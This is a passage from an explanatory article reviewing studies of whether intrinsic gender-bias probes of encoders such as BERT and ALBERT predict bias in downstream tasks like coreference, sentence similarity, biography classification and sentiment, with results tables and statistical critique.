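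They tried two methods. The first was to raise the dropout rate and continue training the public models on Wikipedia. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which makes it harder for the network to rely on any single link between words. The second method was to train new models from scratch on data that included a gender-swapped copy of each sentence containing a gendered word.

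They then tested the models on three tasks. In coreference, the system decides whom a pronoun refers to, and the score is the correlation between its tendency to link "she" to a job and the share of women in that job. In sentence similarity, the system compares "A nurse is walking" with "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking", and the score is again a correlation with the share of women in the job. Of these tests, sentence similarity is the closest to a search system, which ranks documents by how well they match a query.

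The third task is classifying real biographies from the web by profession. For each profession, the gap is the share of women's biographies that the system classified correctly minus the share of men's. The score is the slope of the line that relates this gap to the share of women in the profession. With a slope of 0.29, the gap shifts by about 17 percentage points in women's favour between a profession that is 20% female and one that is 80% female (0.29 × 0.6).

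| Measure | BERT-large | More dropout | Swapped text | ALBERT-large | More dropout | Swapped text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisCo, names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| DisCo, nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Coreference (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Similarity (correlation) | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Biographies (slope) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

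In BERT-large, extra dropout removed about four-fifths of the name score and all of the noun score. Coreference and similarity also improved, but the biography slope didn't change. Swapped text nearly eliminated the noun score and the similarity correlation but barely changed the name score. The biography slope rose slightly, by an amount within the variation between training runs.

ALBERT-large is a worse case for the probe. Extra dropout raised both DisCo scores while the coreference and similarity correlations fell, so an engineer who relied on DisCo would have rejected a change that helped on two tasks. (The paper states that dropout reduced every correlation in ALBERT except DisCo, but the biography slope stayed at 0.36.)

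The improvements may also be smaller than they look. A correlation measures how closely the system's preferences follow the labour statistics, not how large those preferences are, so a model that only became more erratic would score better. In BERT-large, dropout also cut coreference accuracy from 0.93 to 0.88. Webster and colleagues chose the dropout settings that gave the lowest association scores, which makes the method look more effective. They also kept the encoder fixed for coreference, so it could not relearn associations from that task's examples.

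Swapped text succeeds partly because the noun score and the two improved tasks use the same list of gendered words as the swapping. To test whether the effect extends beyond the swapped words, the researchers swapped only names beginning with A to M for another version of BERT-large, choosing each replacement's gender at random. The DisCo score fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for those names, but only from 2.5 to 2.0 for names beginning with N to Z. Replacing each name with another of the same gender also lowered the score for A to M names, to 2.5, although it should have left the link between gender and context intact. When DisCo is run with names, it may therefore partly measure associations with particular names rather than with gender.

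The unmodified encoders show no useful relationship either. In the published figures for the six BERT and ALBERT models that Webster and colleagues tested, the biography slope has a correlation of −0.83 with the noun score and 0.09 with the name score. Results from six related models can't establish that a high noun score goes with fairer classification, but they don't support the claim that it goes with less fair classification.

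#### Why the biographies are different

An encoder with no concept of gender would score zero on DisCo, coreference and similarity, because the male and female versions of each test differ only in a gendered word or name. Webster and colleagues note that this doesn't hold for the biographies, since writers may describe men and women differently beyond names and pronouns. For example, writers might often call male surgeons "pioneering" and female surgeons "caring". If most of the surgeons in the training examples are men, the classifier could learn that "pioneering" indicates a surgeon and then recognize fewer of the women, even with every name and pronoun deleted.

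In that case the verbs and adjectives matter a lot, but a lexical probe still wouldn't predict the gap, because it measures which descriptions the encoder expects after "he" and "she", while the gap comes from descriptions that people wrote. Webster and colleagues also warn that the profession labels contain errors because a program collected them, so small changes in the slope mean little.

### Correlations across many models

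Other researchers have compared internal scores with task results across more models. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, studied fixed word vectors from word2vec and fastText rather than encoders. They made the vectors more or less biased and measured each version with WEAT, which compares how close male and female words are to words for careers, science, family and the arts. They then used the vectors in systems for coreference and hate speech detection in English and Spanish.

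The clearest result was a moderate positive correlation for coreference with word2vec. FastText showed no significant correlation on that task, and neither set of vectors showed an overall correlation for English hate speech. Gender in Spanish showed no positive correlation. The Spanish word lists include some adjectives, such as "científico" and "científica" (scientific), but only to balance grammatical gender, so the study didn't test how the vectors represent descriptions of people.

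Part of the problem was that the word lists didn't match the tasks. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words from the tasks' test data. The correlations with coreference became moderate to high, but those with hate speech detection stayed near zero. Even for coreference, vectors with a WEAT score of zero produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

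For encoders, Delobelle and colleagues compared several internal measures of bias with the gender gap in classifying biographies. They used five models, including BERT, RoBERTa and multilingual BERT, and looked only at professions. Some measures correlated strongly with the gap, while others, such as CrowS-Pairs, correlated more weakly. Most of the correlations were negative. The paper says this is expected because the biography measure rises with bias, but that explanation works only if the internal measures fall as bias increases, and CrowS-Pairs rises. With five models, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.88 in either direction to be significant, so chance could explain many of these results.

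Kaneko and colleagues had more data, from 28 models. They took seven encoders from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families and made three debiased versions of each. The internal measures were StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and AULA, which scores whole sentences without hiding any words. They also tested the models on biographies, sentence similarity and inference, in which a system has to recognize that a sentence about an accountant implies nothing about the accountant's gender.

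Each cell gives two values of Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The first value is for the models before fine-tuning, and the second is for the same models afterwards.

| Task | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | −0.02 / 0.24 | −0.17 / −0.17 | −0.20 / 0.11 |
| Similarity | 0.53 / 0.38 | −0.08 / 0.12 | 0.24 / 0.13 |
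| Inference | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.30 / 0.17 |

The highest value, 0.53, means that StereoSet and the similarity task put about three-quarters of the pairs in the same order. The value for biographies, −0.02, is no better than chance. Only 0.53, 0.38 and 0.30 are statistically significant, and even their significance may be overstated, because four versions of one encoder are not four independent models. The benchmark sentences contain verbs and adjectives, but the scores don't separate their effects. All three tasks measure gender, but the benchmarks also cover race and religion, and the paper doesn't mention leaving those sentences out.

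Debiasing generally lowered the internal scores and the similarity score but raised bias in the biography and inference tasks. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that the encoders relearned their biases during fine-tuning, because the tasks' bias scores rose during training. A rising score is weak evidence by itself, since a system that has barely begun to learn performs about equally badly for everyone. The better evidence is that the debiased models largely lost their advantage over the originals.

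Webster and colleagues found more lasting effects on the similarity task, where their altered versions of BERT kept lower gender correlations throughout fine-tuning. This may be because similarity has only about 5,700 training examples, compared with 251,000 for biographies and 393,000 for inference, so an encoder has much less chance to relearn an association.

#### A score close to a lexical probe

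*How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to comparing a lexical probe with a task. It tests BERT-large and ALBERT-large with Kurita and colleagues' score and with a reversed version, which fixes the gendered word and measures the probability of stereotyped words. The reversed version works in the same direction as a lexical probe, but its example words are nouns such as "nurse", "softball" and "warrior", not verbs, adverbs or adjectives.

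Of the three debiasing methods tested, Sent-debias gave the lowest reversed score in BERT-large. It removes the direction associated with gender from the encoder's vectors. It did not significantly narrow the gap in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, but it made the system's predictions change less when the researchers swapped a biography's gendered words.

One would expect that pattern if a lexical probe predicts only one kind of bias. The probe changes only a pronoun, so it resembles the swapping test much more than a comparison of real men's and women's biographies. Results from one debiasing method are weak evidence, though, and Tokpo and colleagues attribute the method's success to its altering the whole-text vector that the classifier uses.

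Deleting or swapping gendered words in the task's own training biographies narrowed the accuracy gap more. Combining swapped biographies with an encoder pretrained on swapped text gave the best result. A probe run before fine-tuning can't measure the effect of changes to the task's training data.

Measurement problems don't seem to explain all the weak correlations. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 models and found that intrinsic and extrinsic measures need not correlate even after corrections for mismatched definitions, noisy test data and differences in experimental set-up. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that an internal score can change while behaviour stays the same, and treats bias as a family of measurements that depend on context.

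### Film reviews with the gender changed

If probes predict the effect of swapping gendered words better than they predict error rates, they should do relatively well on sentiment classifiers. Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, fine-tuned seven encoders to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They made two versions of each test review, one in which all the gendered words were male and one in which they were all female, and compared the two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

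Of 63 classifiers trained under different conditions, 57 rated the male and female versions significantly differently, with 41 rating the male version higher and 16 the female. The differences were tiny, averaging between 0.0016 and 0.0172 when direction is ignored, and were significant mainly because there were 25,000 test reviews. A shift of this size would rarely change how a review is classified, but it could affect a ranking of films with nearly equal scores.

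Jentzsch and Turan conclude that the bias comes from the pretrained encoders, because removing or balancing gendered words in the training reviews made little difference. Their figures for balanced reviews partly contradict this. The paper lists five classifiers as not significantly biased, although its totals imply six, and all five were trained on balanced reviews. RoBERTa-base's average preference for male versions was between 0.0016 and 0.0020 after training on the original reviews and practically zero after training on balanced ones.

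The average size of the change, regardless of direction, fell much less. But that measure also includes shifts unrelated to a preference for either gender, since replacing almost any word can change a rating slightly. Swapping neutral words, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", would show how large those shifts are.

ALBERT's differences were about twice as large as those of BERT and RoBERTa, and DistilBERT's were about half as large. DisCo would not have predicted ALBERT's result, because ALBERT-large scored lower on it than BERT-large with both names and nouns. Less accurate classifiers also tended to show larger differences, so ALBERT's result may partly reflect how well it learned the task. Jentzsch and Turan did not examine the encoders' fills, so their study can't show whether a model that predicts "brilliant" for men also rates films about men more highly.

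### Short tests and realistic uses

Short tests might predict behaviour better for text generators than for encoders, because people read what generators write. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Bias in Language Models* with seven generators, three from the Llama 2 family and four from Flan-PaLM. They compared short tests, such as the probability of a male or female word after "accountant is", with three longer tasks that people might give a model: writing bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for learners of English.

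They call the longer tasks RUTEd evaluations, for "realistic use and tangible effects". For both kinds of test, they measured how far the model was from an even split between men and women, how much it favoured men, and how closely it followed job stereotypes.

The middle-sized Llama model was the least biased of the three sizes on all three short tests, but on only two of the nine combinations of measure and realistic task. Picking a size at random would identify the least biased model in three of the nine on average. Results for Flan-PaLM were similar. Nine related comparisons can't rule out a weak relationship between bias on the short tests and bias on the realistic tasks, but they are hard to reconcile with a strong one.

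Results on the realistic tasks were also inconsistent with one another, so a fair result for bedtime stories is weak evidence of a fair result for user profiles. A better short test is therefore unlikely to predict all of them. The study covers only gender and occupation, includes no encoders, and doesn't compare the verbs or adjectives in the stories.

### Noise, mismatched tasks and visible fills

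Weak correlations don't prove that an encoder's associations have no effect. Scores that change with the wording of a prompt are noisy, and noise hides real relationships. In the standard statistical model,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score A × reliability of score B)

where reliability is the correlation a score would have with itself if someone repeated the test with equivalent prompts. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.5, researchers will observe about 0.4, and with only a few models they could easily miss it. This is a good reason not to declare the encoder's associations harmless. It doesn't help an engineer who wants to use the score to choose a model, because a score too noisy to show a correlation is also too noisy to guide the choice.

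Mismatched tasks or data are the more useful explanation, because researchers can do something about them. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) found that internal scores correlated less with bias in occupation prediction than with bias in coreference, so results from one task don't carry over to another. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with task results when both used the same dataset. When the researchers calculated the measure on WinoBias sentences instead, the correlation almost disappeared (r² = 0.025).

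A lexical probe would therefore be most likely to predict a system's behavior if its sentences came from the system's own task. Most existing probes use sentences such as "She is a [MASK] worker", which come from no particular task. For a system that sorts biographies, a tester could mask verbs and adjectives in real biographies, switch the names and pronouns, and record how much the encoder's predictions for the masked words change. The tester could repeat this with several encoders, fine-tune each one to sort biographies, and check whether the encoders whose predictions changed most also change their sorting decisions most when the gender is switched.

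Fills matter directly when a product displays them. A writing aid built on an encoder might suggest "led" for a gap after "he" and "attended" for the same gap after "she", and some writers would accept the suggestion. That could make a reference letter less favourable to a woman, whether or not a classifier reads it. For such an aid, the probe measures the product's behaviour directly, and the cut-off at five words isn't arbitrary if the aid displays five suggestions.

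The prompts would still have to resemble what users write. Lum and colleagues criticize their own realistic tasks on this point, because they did not base the wording on a systematic review of real prompts. They consider a 2023 study of generated letters of recommendation one of the closest to their ideal, because the letters have an obvious use and a biased description could harm the person described.
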